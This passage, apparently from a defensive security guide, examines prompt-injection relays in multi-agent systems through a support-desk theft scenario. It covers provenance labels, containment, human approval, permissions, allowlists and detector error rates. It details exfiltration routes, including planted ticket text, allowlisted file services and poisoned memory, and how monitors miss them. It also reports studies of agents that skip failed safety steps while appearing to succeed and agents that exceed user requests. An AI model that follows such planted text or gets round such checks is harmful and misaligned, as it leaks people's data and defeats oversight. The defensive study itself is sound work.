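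On its own benchmark of 5,380 recorded runs, Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. The judge handled only 3.1% of decisions. On 670 runs from two existing benchmarks, without retraining, Agent-Sentry still blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs.

Sequeira and Iqbal attribute much of the fall to how users worded their requests. In the existing benchmarks, a user might ask an agent to pay the bill in a file, so the recipient and the amount both come from untrusted text. In their own benchmark, the user usually supplies at least one of these details. The problem in the existing benchmarks is another form of over-labelling, because a legitimate value from a file has the same source as a planted one. Support staff who write "deal with ticket 4821" would produce many such cases.

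The paper's main result on the existing benchmarks is better, with 95.1% of harmless runs allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked. But Sequeira and Iqbal built that version's rules and list of approved values from the same runs they scored it on. When they held back the test runs, it allowed 87.1% of harmless runs and blocked 93.2% of attacks, which is a fairer guide to how it would perform on a new system. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of the attacks in these benchmarks but allowed only 31% of harmless runs.

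### Labels that agents can't write

Agent-Sentry relies on the agent to report its sources, but an attacker tries to control that agent. Agent-Sentry's software therefore checks whether a value supposedly copied from a trusted source appears there, and also looks for the value in earlier untrusted text. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that these checks reduce the risk of false reports but don't remove it.

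In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) take the job of tracing where instructions and data came from away from the agents. They studied instructions hidden in an image, which become readable text only when a tool extracts them. The agent that extracts the text may then pass it on like any other result.

Their method is *decode-time provenance binding*. The software between the agents and the tools labels the extracted text untrusted as soon as the tool returns it, and signs the label with a key that the agents never receive. Anything produced from that text is untrusted too. The agents get an identifier that they can pass to one another, while the software keeps its own record of what each item depends on and which untrusted items have entered each agent's context.

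Before a critical call, such as sending email, the software checks its record of where instructions and data came from and blocks the call if it depends on anything untrusted. Both the record and the signature on each label turned out to be necessary. Without the record, a hijacked agent could present a genuine label that belonged to an unrelated, trusted value. When labels were unsigned, a forged one deceived a checker on another system that had no access to the record.

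Without a defence, all 24 test attacks leaked secrets. With a keyword scanner, 15 succeeded, and with the signed labels none did. A simpler tracker with unsigned labels also stopped all 24, as long as everything stayed within one system. The agents ran on one very small model, which matters less than usual because ordinary code decides what to block.

The default settings would not be enough for ticket 4821, because only tools that extract concealed or encoded text create untrusted labels. The software would treat a plain-text ticket as trusted. A company would have to add its ticket-reading tool to the list of tools that create untrusted labels, and the software would then block every email that followed from a ticket.

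Yocam and colleagues handle such false blocks with *promotion*, in which a person or a policy approves one specific item and the software logs the approval. In their test of three legitimate tasks, the software blocked a payment that used an invoice number read from an image. After promotion, all three tasks succeeded, and an attack through the same tool still failed. Three tasks are too few to show how often employees would have to approve items in practice.

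### Whether labels survive a delegation

| Method | When it acts | Who assigns the labels | Do they survive a delegation? | Could a hijacked agent falsify them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Before the call | The company labels sources, and software carries the labels | Only if the software attaches them to the delegation | Not directly, since the agent doesn't write them |
| NeuroTaint | After the run | The auditing software, from the log | Yes, if the log covers both agents | Not directly, though the log includes the agent's reasoning |
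| AgentTracer | After an incident | A model that reads the log | Only if the log leads back to the user's request | Partly, through false reasoning |
| Agent-Sentry | Before the call | The agent, with checks by software | Not without changes | Yes, within the limits of the checks |
| Decode-time binding | Before the call | Software between agents and tools | Yes, in messages that the software carries | No, if the key and record are secure |

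Agent-Sentry would have trouble with the support desk even if every agent reported its sources accurately. The mail agent receives the orchestrator's delegation as the user's message, so it would correctly report that address X came from the user's message, and the software would find X there. To fix this, the harness would have to replace the label "user's message" with the labels of the orchestrator's delegation.

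AgentTracer has a similar weakness. It looks for the nearest user request, which in the mail agent's log would be the orchestrator's order to send the list. An investigator would have to give AgentTracer the whole chain, starting with the employee's request. NeuroTaint has been tested on cases closer to this one, since TaintBench includes 30 that cross sessions or agents. NeuroTaint missed two of them.

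With decode-time binding, labels could still be verified after ten relays between agents, and an untrusted label on one agent's result also blocked a critical call by the agent that received it. The guarantee doesn't cover messages sent outside the harness. A reworded instruction sent that way arrives without a label, so the harness needs to carry every delegation, reply and shared file.

### Labels and the user's request compared

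Checking labels and checking an action against the user's request fail in different cases, because the first depends on where an instruction came from and the second on what the user wanted.

| Case at the support desk | Labels | Check against the request |
|---|---|---|
| A planted directive sends the customer list to X | Alarm at step 7 | Can refuse at step 6 |
| The employee asks for a reply to the customer, and a directive puts other customers' records in it | Alarm | May approve, since the employee asked for the email |
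| An agent misreads its task and emails the list to the wrong partner, with no outside text involved | No alarm | Refuses |
| A planted directive makes an agent delete records | No alarm, because no private data leaves | Refuses |
| The mail agent sends an ordinary reply to a customer | False alarm | Approves |
| The employee pastes the ticket into the request | No alarm, because the text counts as the employee's | May approve |

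Labels are most useful in the second case, where the employee approved the email but not its contents. The request check works better when an agent goes too far on its own, and it produces fewer false alarms on routine work.

A company can use the labels to choose which calls to compare with the request. Of the 60 daily replies, the request check should clear those that contain only the customer's own details and go to the customer's registered address, leaving few enough alarms for a person to read. But a theft succeeds whenever the request check wrongly approves a call that the labels flagged.

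The harness can also pass the labels, in a fixed form, to a judge that sees no tool results.

The customer probably typed the registered address, so under strict rules it is as untrusted as the ticket. The company has to decide when to trust it, for example after the customer confirms it through a link sent to that address, and ordinary code should then mark it as trusted. If an agent that has read the ticket can update the address on file, an attacker could have the stolen list sent to a "registered" address.

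## Acting on an alarm and limiting what a miss can cost

An alarm helps only if the harness acts on it, and the right response depends on how far the theft has progressed. At step 3 of the support-desk trace, an outsider's text has only reached one agent. At step 7, the next action would leak the customer list, which can't be undone.

### Choosing a response

The harness can deny an action, warn the agent, remove the suspicious text, hold the action for a person to review, or stop the whole run. Tallam adds finer responses, such as narrowing an agent's permissions and letting it continue, or undoing an action that has already taken effect, which works for a record update but not for an email.

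| Where the alarm comes | Suitable response | Response to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Read (step 3) | Strip the text, or pass on only fixed fields such as the order number | Stopping the run, since these alarms are often false |
| Return (step 5) | Keep the free text from the orchestrator and review what the sub-agent did | A warning alone |
| Delegation (step 6) | Deny, and tell the orchestrator why | Unlimited retries |
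| Send (step 7) | Hold for a person, or stop the run if private data is going to an address from untrusted text | A warning, because the email can't be recalled |

Stripping should be limited to text that has raised an alarm. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that keeps untrusted text away from the main agent. When the system cleaned every tool result, attacks succeeded 0.18% of the time, but the agent completed only 51% of harmless tasks. When it cleaned a result only after blocking an action based on it, attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time and the agent completed 64% of harmless tasks. At the support desk, a false alarm does little harm because the employee can still read the original ticket.

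Claude Code only adds a warning to a suspicious reply. The support desk can discard a suspicious reply from a ticket agent and ask again, because the agent works for only seconds.

A denied agent usually tries something else. In Anthropic's auto mode, a denial comes with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present. A single false alarm therefore leads to one retry. A support desk could set a much lower limit, and stop a chain of agents at its first denial if the ticket had already raised an alarm.

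Telling agents not to work around a block may not be enough. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, gave agents tasks with a required safety step, such as scanning a file before uploading it, and then made some of the tools fail. When the failure affected the safety step, agents went ahead without the protection in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when the failure was random. They still finished the task in 39 of these 50 unprotected runs, so a user would have seen a success. In a further test, agents in 68 runs kept planning unprotected actions after genuine notice that a check had failed.

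These were failed checks rather than refusals by a detector, but an agent trying to finish its task may respond to both in the same way. Ma and colleagues' remedy was to check the required conditions at the time of the upload or query, whichever tool the agent used. They saw no violations in 576 runs with this check, against 97 in 288 runs without it. At the support desk, a denial at step 6 should therefore bar the chain from sending the customer list outside by any route, including a ticket update. If it barred only the mail tool, the orchestrator could send the list another way.

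### Containing the chain

Stopping the mail agent leaves the orchestrator running with the "required follow-up" in its context, and the ticket agent still holding the customer list. Containment has to cover everything with the same chain identifier:

1. Pause every agent in the chain, including siblings that are working on other parts of the request, and cancel waiting calls. Pause any other session that received a message from the chain.
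2. Copy the log and the agents' contexts before closing anything.
3. Revoke the credentials that the chain used, and replace any password or key that an agent read.
4. Quarantine the notes, summaries and files that the chain wrote.
5. Quarantine the ticket, or the next employee who opens it may start the theft again.

If the email has already gone out, these measures only prevent the next one. The company can then use the log entry for step 4 to identify whose records it has lost and whom it has to notify.

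Revoking credentials is simple if the chain of agents has its own. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, in which each session gets a token with reduced rights. Revoking that token leaves the user's login intact. If agents act as the logged-in user, as ServiceNow's do by default, cutting them off may also cut off the employee.

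The directive can also survive in shared caches, shared memory and the error details that software keeps for retries. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists these places and argues more generally that agents with separate stores would contain the damage better. Marking a stored note as revoked may not be enough. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five agent-memory systems an outdated company policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question. Two of the systems, one of them only with a non-default setting, returned the revoked policy every time and ranked it above the current one. Agents then took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the models to disregard superseded facts reduced this to 37.2%, and a filter in the store that withheld revoked records reduced it to zero.

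Most of those records were a company's own old rules, not an attacker's text. In one scenario closer to the support desk, the store held a revoked instruction to grant access, and agents obeyed it in 115 of 180 trials. After a clean-up, a defender should query the memory the way an ordinary agent would and check that the note does not come back.

Finding the note is a separate problem, because a summary may share no wording with the ticket. *memorywire* (2026), which describes a format for agent memory, reports a test of ways to recover a store planted with 30 harmful entries. Doing nothing and wiping everything both score zero. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, while records of each entry's origin worked best. The format's developers made the benchmark themselves, but the result is plausible because the planted entries were believable false facts. The support desk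 can search by origin too, using the chain identifier stored with each note. An investigator also has to trace any later chain that read the note, because its agents may have written notes of their own.

The request can then start again in fresh contexts. Wen and colleagues tested unprotected agents and found that, in tasks with four tool calls, planted text succeeded 61% of the time when it was in the first result and 15% when it was in the second. They attribute the difference to agents rereading the text at every later step, though an early injection also has more steps left in which to act. Depending on the source of the injection, *PropGuard* (2026) discards a corrupted tool result or removes planted passages from memory, then has the agent redo its answer.

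Investigators can accidentally spread an injected instruction to more agents. After an internal exercise, Anthropic employees posted the malicious prompt in a Slack channel to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked it up. Investigators should describe what the instruction does in their incident report and store the original text where no agent can read it.

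None of this is a tested procedure. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, still lists cleaning up poisoned memory, replacing credentials and notifying affected systems as directions for research.

### Approval by people

Holding an email for a person to approve assumes that the person will read the request. Anthropic tested this assumption in a study published in August 2026. A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

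The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic commissioned the study and reported it in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not risking their own code, and the announcement gives no count of the harmless commands the classifier blocked in the study. One blatant command per session is also not much like a polite delegation that asks for a customer list. But only a very large bias could explain a gap of 800 to six, and users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use, which supports the same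 conclusion.

The same users do reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, also gives a better picture of human reviewers. The study had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise 18 everyday actions by a simulated agent, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third wrote standing rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never").

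The rule-writers blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group. Based on these counts, the people who approved every action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, slightly more than the automated reviewer. Yan's participants may have done so much better than Anthropic's testers because they faced 18 prompts about familiar things such as spending money, but the tasks differed in too many ways to be sure.

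Approval works less well when the prompts are unhelpful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that an approval prompt restate what the user wanted, tie the approval to the exact action, show the combined consequence and make only claims the user can check. For step 7, the prompt might read: "You asked for a summary of ticket 4821. The mail agent wants to email 4,000 customer records to X. This address appears in the ticket but in no customer account." Ordinary code should write the prompt from the log, because an agent's explanation could repeat the attacker's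 reasons.

A human check makes sense when it is rare, the action can't be undone and the reviewer knows what the user wanted. At the support desk, that means a person checks replies that carry other customers' records, not all 60 replies a day. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a suitable order, in which rules block forbidden actions, other rules allow low-risk ones, and people review only the rest. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

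NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* adds that each exception needs a new approval, and that some bans should hold even if the user approves. A company could ban bulk exports to unknown addresses in this way. Users seem to take more care when approving a plan in advance, but that would not have stopped this theft, because the orchestrator would have presented its plan before anyone opened the ticket. A check on the tool itself is a better safeguard here, and ServiceNow's customers could have required one for the tools in Costello's attack.

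### Narrowing permissions at delegation

The measures so far depend on an alarm. Narrower permissions limit the damage when no detector fires. The usual rule is that a sub-agent's permissions must be a subset of its parent's. In Tallam's version, an agent can do only what everyone in its chain may do:

effective permissions = user's ∩ orchestrator's ∩ sub-agent's

Expired permissions no longer count. Under the rule, a hijacked agent can't gain rights by asking a more powerful one for help. It would have helped little in the ServiceNow case, where an administrator started the chain.

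The support desk has the same problem. The employee may read all customer records and send mail, and the orchestrator has to hold both rights in order to pass them on. The intersection leaves the ticket agent able to read the whole list and the mail agent able to write to anybody. The permissions also have to fit the task:

| Employee's request | Ticket agent may | Mail agent may |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise ticket 4821 | Read that ticket and the record of the customer who filed it | Do nothing |
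| Summarise it and reply to the customer | Read the same two items | Send one email to the customer's registered address, without attachments |

In the first row, step 4 fails because the ticket agent can't read the full list, and step 6 fails because the orchestrator doesn't have permission to send mail and so can't delegate it.

In the second row, a rule that lets the mail agent use only the mail tool would still allow the theft, because sending mail is the agent's job. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, limiting tools by role made no difference to injection through messages between agents. The permission therefore also has to specify who can receive the mail. If the attacker is the customer, the email still reaches the attacker, but the ticket agent has read nobody else's record, so there is little to steal.

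Software should set these limits when the employee makes the request, before any agent reads the ticket. If the orchestrator set them after step 5, it might grant the permissions needed to carry out the follow-up item. The drawback is that somebody has to define the permissions for each type of request, and a person has to name the recipient for an unusual one, such as a mailing to a new partner. Tallam has tested the permission logic on its own but not with live agents.

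### Network allowlists and the Cowork case

An *allowlist* names the only network destinations that an agent's software may contact. NVIDIA's red team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them, considers network limits mandatory for coding agents because they stop an agent from sending stolen data to arbitrary sites, even if it has been misled.

That independence from the agent's judgement is valuable when the user's own request is the problem. In an internal test in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious request, and Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. Checking Claude's actions against the user's request would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network and file access could have stopped it. The employee who pastes ticket 4821 into a request is in much the same position.

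However, an allowlist can still let stolen data out through a service it permits. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, the security company PromptArmor showed that text planted in a user's folder could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's account. The upload went to Anthropic's own service, which the allowlist had to permit because Cowork can't work without it, so the filter let the files through. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that another researcher had already disclosed the underlying weakness in Anthropic's chat product.

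Anthropic now treats allowlisting a service as permitting everything that service can do, including storing files for other people. Its fix was a program that inspects traffic to the service and passes only requests made with the session's own credential. The program had to run alongside the agent because a Cowork request looks like any other customer's when it reaches the service.

For each permitted destination, a defender should therefore ask whether outsiders can also hold accounts there. They can on public mail, file sharing and code hosting services. The support desk's mail agent has a less visible version of the same problem. All its mail goes through the company's own mail server, so a network filter can't distinguish a message to a customer from one to X. Only a rule about recipients, enforced at the mail server or in the harness, can do that.

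### Sub-agents that contain untrusted text

Sub-agents make relays possible, but they can also keep planted text away from the agents that make decisions. In AgentSys, which Wen and colleagues published in February 2026, the main agent never reads a tool's raw output. Each call works as follows:

1. Before the tool runs, the main agent states which fields it wants back, such as a name and an email address.
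2. The tool's output goes to a short-lived worker that has neither the user's request nor the conversation.
3. The worker extracts the fields. If it tries a further call that could change or send something, a separate model compares the call with the user's request, without seeing any tool output.
4. If that model refuses, the system strips instruction-like text from the output, and the worker starts again, up to a fixed number of times.
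5. Ordinary code checks the form of the worker's answer before it reaches the main agent.

Wen and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak model:

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.66% | 63.54% |
| Isolated workers only | 2.19% | 56.10% |
| Checks and stripping, without isolation | 8.62% | 62.49% |
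| Full AgentSys | 0.78% | 64.36% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 29.97% |

Isolation accounted for most of the drop in successful attacks, and the other parts of AgentSys mainly restored harmless tasks that isolation had caused to fail. On a second benchmark, attacks on the full system succeeded 4.25% of the time. Attacks adapted to the design succeeded 2.06% of the time on AgentDojo overall and 6.94% in its banking tasks. AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

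In the code, the check in the last step requires an answer in valid JSON, a standard data format, but does not require the values to match the requested fields. A text field can still carry an instruction, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The main agent's own calls also skip the separate model's review, so an instruction that got through in a text field would not be checked again. At the support desk, the orchestrator's delegation to the mail agent would be such a call.

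A company that copies the design should therefore avoid free-text fields where it can, and keep the check at step 6. It should also split the ticket agent, which now reads text written by strangers while it has access to every customer's record. A worker with no other tools could read the ticket and return the order number, and ordinary code could use that number to fetch the one record the task needs.

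## Testing the detector and setting its threshold

A support desk that narrows its agents' permissions and keeps a check at step 6 still needs to test how often that check misses a theft or blocks an ordinary delegation. Published error rates are a poor substitute because they depend heavily on the test cases. Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate for auto mode on over-eager actions from real sessions, whereas Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 81% in *Measuring the Permission Gate*.

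Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 maintenance requests, such as cancelling the user's old jobs in a queue that also held other people's. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 that went beyond the request and blocked 22 of the 111 that didn't. More than a third of the 253 were edits to project files, which skip the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did review. The researchers deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the two miss rates don't contradict each other. Their test included no injected instructions or data theft, so a support desk can't use its figures either.

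### What the test set needs

It helps to pair each attack in the test set with a harmless case in which the agents do nearly the same thing because the user asked for it.

| Route or form | Attack | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| Down from the orchestrator | The orchestrator reads ticket 4821 itself and tells the mail agent to send the customer list to X | A marketing manager asks the orchestrator to send the list to a mailing agency |
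| Up to the orchestrator and down again | The ticket agent returns a "required follow-up" to send the list | The employee asks for a reply with whatever the customer needs, and the customer needs a copy of their own invoice |
| Sideways | A ticket-sorting agent gets another agent to copy a restricted ticket into the attacker's | An employee asks the same agents to merge two tickets about one fault |
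| Only the data moves | The reply to the customer contains other customers' records | The reply contains the customer's own record |
| Several sessions | A note saved while reading one ticket causes an export weeks later | An employee saves an instruction to send a monthly report, and a later session sends it |

Testers should include several wordings of each attack, because agents reword a directive at every hop. They should collect these wordings by running the agents on the planted ticket and saving the messages they write, not by writing the delegations by hand. At step 6, the detector reads the text that the company's own orchestrator writes from the ticket. Running the same ticket through two or three models gives a wider range of wordings.

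Unless the test set includes harmless sessions that closely resemble the attacks, a detector can score well by flagging everything that has the outline of an attack. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector whose false positive rate was first measured only on sessions containing a failed attack. When tested on 4,160 harmless sessions, in which agents could recall stored facts and then email a status report to their team, it raised a false alarm in 41%. The rate tracked how often the agent looked something up before sending, which a mail agent does before almost any reply. Manuals and how-to articles also belong in the harmless half of the test set, because most false positives in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) came from legitimate text that reads like instructions.

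The tests should use invented customers and a mail server that delivers nothing. *CodeIPI*, the UK AI Security Institute's public test of coding agents, plants fake secrets, called *canaries*, in an environment with no outside connections. At the support desk, the canaries would be a few dozen made-up customer records with unusual names, which would probably remain in a summary. If a canary appears in a message to X, the test records a theft.

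Testers can label tool results with Liu's method, which makes the same tool calls with and without the planted text and counts a result as injected if the two outputs differ. Searching for the planted sentence would have missed some injected results, because AgentDojo changes the line breaks when it formats the text. Comparing outputs doesn't work for messages that a model writes, since two runs would differ even without planted text.

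An attack that fails against an unprotected system can't show whether the detector works. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have looked highly effective. The three attacks that *MetaPI* (2026) examines in detail had all succeeded in a working environment without a defence. A support desk should first run every attack with the detector switched off. If its agents ignore them all, it can still test the detector on messages from a weaker model that obeyed the injected instructions.

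Some of the test tickets should come from someone who didn't help tune the detector. Splitting one collection into training and test halves isn't enough. PIGuard was trained on half of BIPIA's attacks, and its detection rate fell only from 97.9% to 95.1% when Liu restricted the test to the half it hadn't seen. Both halves came from the same source and were embedded in the same kinds of documents, so the high score didn't predict the detector's poor results on AgentDojo.

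### What to measure

Suppose a company runs 100 attacks. In 70 of them the agents ignore the directive. In 24 the detector raises an alarm before the email goes out, in three it raises one afterwards, and in three it raises none. Four measures describe the result:

- **End-to-end theft** is the share of all attack runs in which private data reached the outsider. Here it is 6 of 100, because a late alarm doesn't bring the email back.
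- **Miss rate** covers only the 30 runs in which there was something to catch. It is 3 of 30, or 10%, if a late alarm counts as a catch and 20% if it doesn't.
- **False positives per call and per task** come from the harmless twins and from ordinary work.
- **Time of alarm** is the step at which the detector first fired, compared with the step at which data left.

A better model can lower the theft rate without changing the miss rate, so a company that reports only the theft rate may credit its detector for an improvement that came from the model. For a system that faces the same planted text every day, OMNI-LEAK's expected number of queries per leak is another way to express the theft rate.

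Recording how far each attack got also helps. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) notes that WASP, a set of tests for web agents, separates partial progress from a completed attack. If a run ends with a refusal at step 6, no data has been lost, but two agents have already followed an outsider's instructions.

*Silent Egress* (2026) measures theft by counting the requests that reach an attacker's server. None did in 120 control runs with harmless pages, as expected, since nothing in those pages would send an agent to that server. The count is a clear measure of theft, but it can't be used to estimate how often a detector would raise false alarms at a desk that writes to outsiders all day.

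A company also has to decide whether referring an action to a person for review counts as catching it. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of pattern rules and four language-model judges on 560 dangerous actions. One judge referred 47 of them to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses, and switching between the two reversed five of the study's conclusions. Since Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, counting referrals as misses seems wiser unless the company has tested its own reviewers.

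### How many alarms are real

Thefts are rare, so most alarms will be false even if the detector is accurate. If ten of 1,000,000 tool calls are thefts, a detector with the error rates that Anthropic published for auto mode in March (0.4% false positives and a 5.7% miss rate on synthetic exfiltration) would raise about 4,000 false alarms and catch about nine of the thefts.

- True alarms: 10 × (1 − 0.057) ≈ 9
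- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.004 ≈ 4,000

About one alarm in 425 is real. In general, if a share *b* of calls are thefts, *m* is the miss rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *b*(1 − *m*) / (*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is this small, the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on *f*. Halving the miss rate would catch only about one more theft per three million calls, and there would still be 4,000 false alarms per million. For half of all alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be below one in 100,000. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 320,000 harmless calls without a single false alarm. CodeIPI recorded no false positives in any run, but it has only ten harmless cases, so the true rate could be as high as 26%.

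Checking fewer calls is an easier way to improve the ratio of true alarms to false ones. If only 20,000 of the million calls send anything outside the company, and all ten thefts are among them, a detector that checks only those calls gives about 80 false alarms and nine true ones. This assumes the false positive rate stays at 0.4%, but it may well be higher because external messages are harder to judge than most calls.

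False positives also add up within a task. If a task involves ten independent checks at 0.4% each, the detector flags

1 − 0.996^10 = 3.9%

of harmless tasks, and with 100 checks it flags 33%. Anthropic mentions that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a denial by auto mode, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is doing real work. At 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce that figure if the classifier reviewed 26 calls per session. The 10% is therefore compatible with a classifier that stops real mistakes and with one that stops none.

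False alarms are seldom independent, because one odd-looking customer record can set off a detector at several steps. In Liu's data, the original Prompt Guard flagged 31.9% of harmless AgentDojo tool results. Tasks averaged 3.5 results each, so independent false alarms would have affected about 74% of tasks. The actual figure was 53.6%, although some of the gap arises because the tasks differed in length. A company should count flagged tasks directly instead of estimating the number from the rate per call.

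### Choosing the threshold

Running only the first stage of auto mode is like lowering the threshold for flagging calls. The first stage alone has a false positive rate of 8.5% and misses 1.8% of synthetic exfiltration. On the million calls above, it would raise about 85,000 false alarms and catch 9.8 thefts, compared with 4,000 false alarms and 9.4 thefts for both stages together. That is more than 200,000 additional false alarms for each additional theft caught. Using the first stage alone therefore suits only agents that make few calls, such as the mail agent.

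One way to set the threshold is to start from the number of alarms staff can read. If the desk sends 1,000 external messages a day and someone has time for five alarms, the false positive rate can't exceed 0.5%. The company then finds the threshold that gives 0.5% on harmless messages from its own logs, and measures both error rates on messages it didn't use to set the threshold. Liu chose his thresholds on the same harmless texts he then scored, and he acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

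The right threshold also depends on what an alarm triggers. If the agent only has to try another way, as in auto mode, thousands of false alarms may be tolerable. False alarms that call a person or stop a run have to be much rarer. A desk could use a sensitive setting that makes the orchestrator rewrite its delegation, and a less sensitive one that stops the chain.

Small samples make all these rates less certain than they look. Anthropic's 0.4% rate comes from about 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls, so the true rate for that kind of work probably lies between 0.3% and 0.5%. At a 0.4% rate, a company that tests 500 harmless calls would expect two false alarms but could easily see none or four.

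The company has to rerun the test whenever the model behind the detector changes, and it may not notice the change. Yang requested one judge model by name and got a different version in 50 of 112 batches. In most of those batches, the only sign was a field recording which model had answered, so a detector's log should include that field.

### Which checks fail together

Adding checks helps only if they miss different thefts. Three checks that each miss 20% of thefts together miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% if their errors are independent, but still miss 20% if they all fail on the same inputs. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) argues that a defender has to measure how much the misses overlap and can't infer it from how different two detectors look.

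Yang's measurements give the clearest picture for actions by agents:

| Pair | Each alone misses | Expected if independent | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Pattern rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge caught only about half of what the first had missed. Pairs of judges from different vendors did little better, at least where Yang had reliable records of which model answered. Some actions are probably hard for every model, but Yang's data weren't enough to separate that from a weakness the judges share. The rules process the same text in a completely different way, and Yang found no sign that their errors were linked to the judges'.

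A detector's low error rate doesn't show how much it adds to the others. When Yang added a set of rules for cloud services, the rules alone missed 20% fewer dangerous actions, counting referrals to a person as misses. But the new rules added nothing to a group of three judges, because at least one judge had already caught each of those actions. Independence from the other detectors isn't enough either, since the original rules missed 53% of one set of actions they didn't cover. Nobody in the study was trying to get past the detectors, so an attacker who knew the rules could do much better than these figures suggest.

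In the support desk, these checks are likely to fail together:

- **An injection classifier on the ticket and another on the ticket agent's reply.** A directive in polite business language can get past both.
- **The checks at delegation, at each action and on return, if one model does all three.** Having misread "deal with ticket 4821" as permission once, it will probably do so again.
- **Labels and a rule about recipients.** Both depend on the list of external sinks, so both miss a theft through a record update that nobody listed.
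- **Labels and the check against the user's request, when the employee has pasted in the ticket.** Both treat the attacker's words as the employee's.

Apart from that last case, labels and the request check tend to miss different thefts. Liu's results suggest that two detectors that read text can also complement each other. Sheltron caught 87% of the BIPIA attacks that changed how a model answered the user's question, but 16% of those that planted harmful code. One of Liu's language-model judges caught 1% of the first group and 61% of the second.

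### The two commissioned tests of auto mode

Anthropic paid two outside organisations to test auto mode before making it the default in August. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to test for data theft and other failures. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

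Apollo then retested the classifier, including on a set of attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate over both sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, the new one missed nearly 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks.

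Anthropic warns that the 7% is not a rate for real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points. The announcement gives no false positive rate for the strengthened classifier, so readers can't tell whether the gain came from better judgement or from blocking more. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no miss rates, but it raises the question of whether a monitor should step in when a risky change first appears or when someone runs or publishes it. A relay makes this question pressing. Blocking early may stop harmless work, while blocking late leaves few chances to act. At the support desk, this is the choice between steps 4 and 7.

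The second company, Trajectory Labs, tested injection directly. It wrote 72 scenarios with planted text meant to cause harm such as data theft or fraud, and ran each ten times.

| System | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5) with auto mode | 0 of 720 |
| The latest Claude models with no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
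| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The models resisted nearly every attack in this test without auto mode, so auto mode could have reduced the success rate by at most 0.09 percentage points. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector works. Codex's figures are more informative about its detector, since Auto-review prevented roughly two-thirds of the attacks that succeeded under full access. Anthropic adds that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the comparison.

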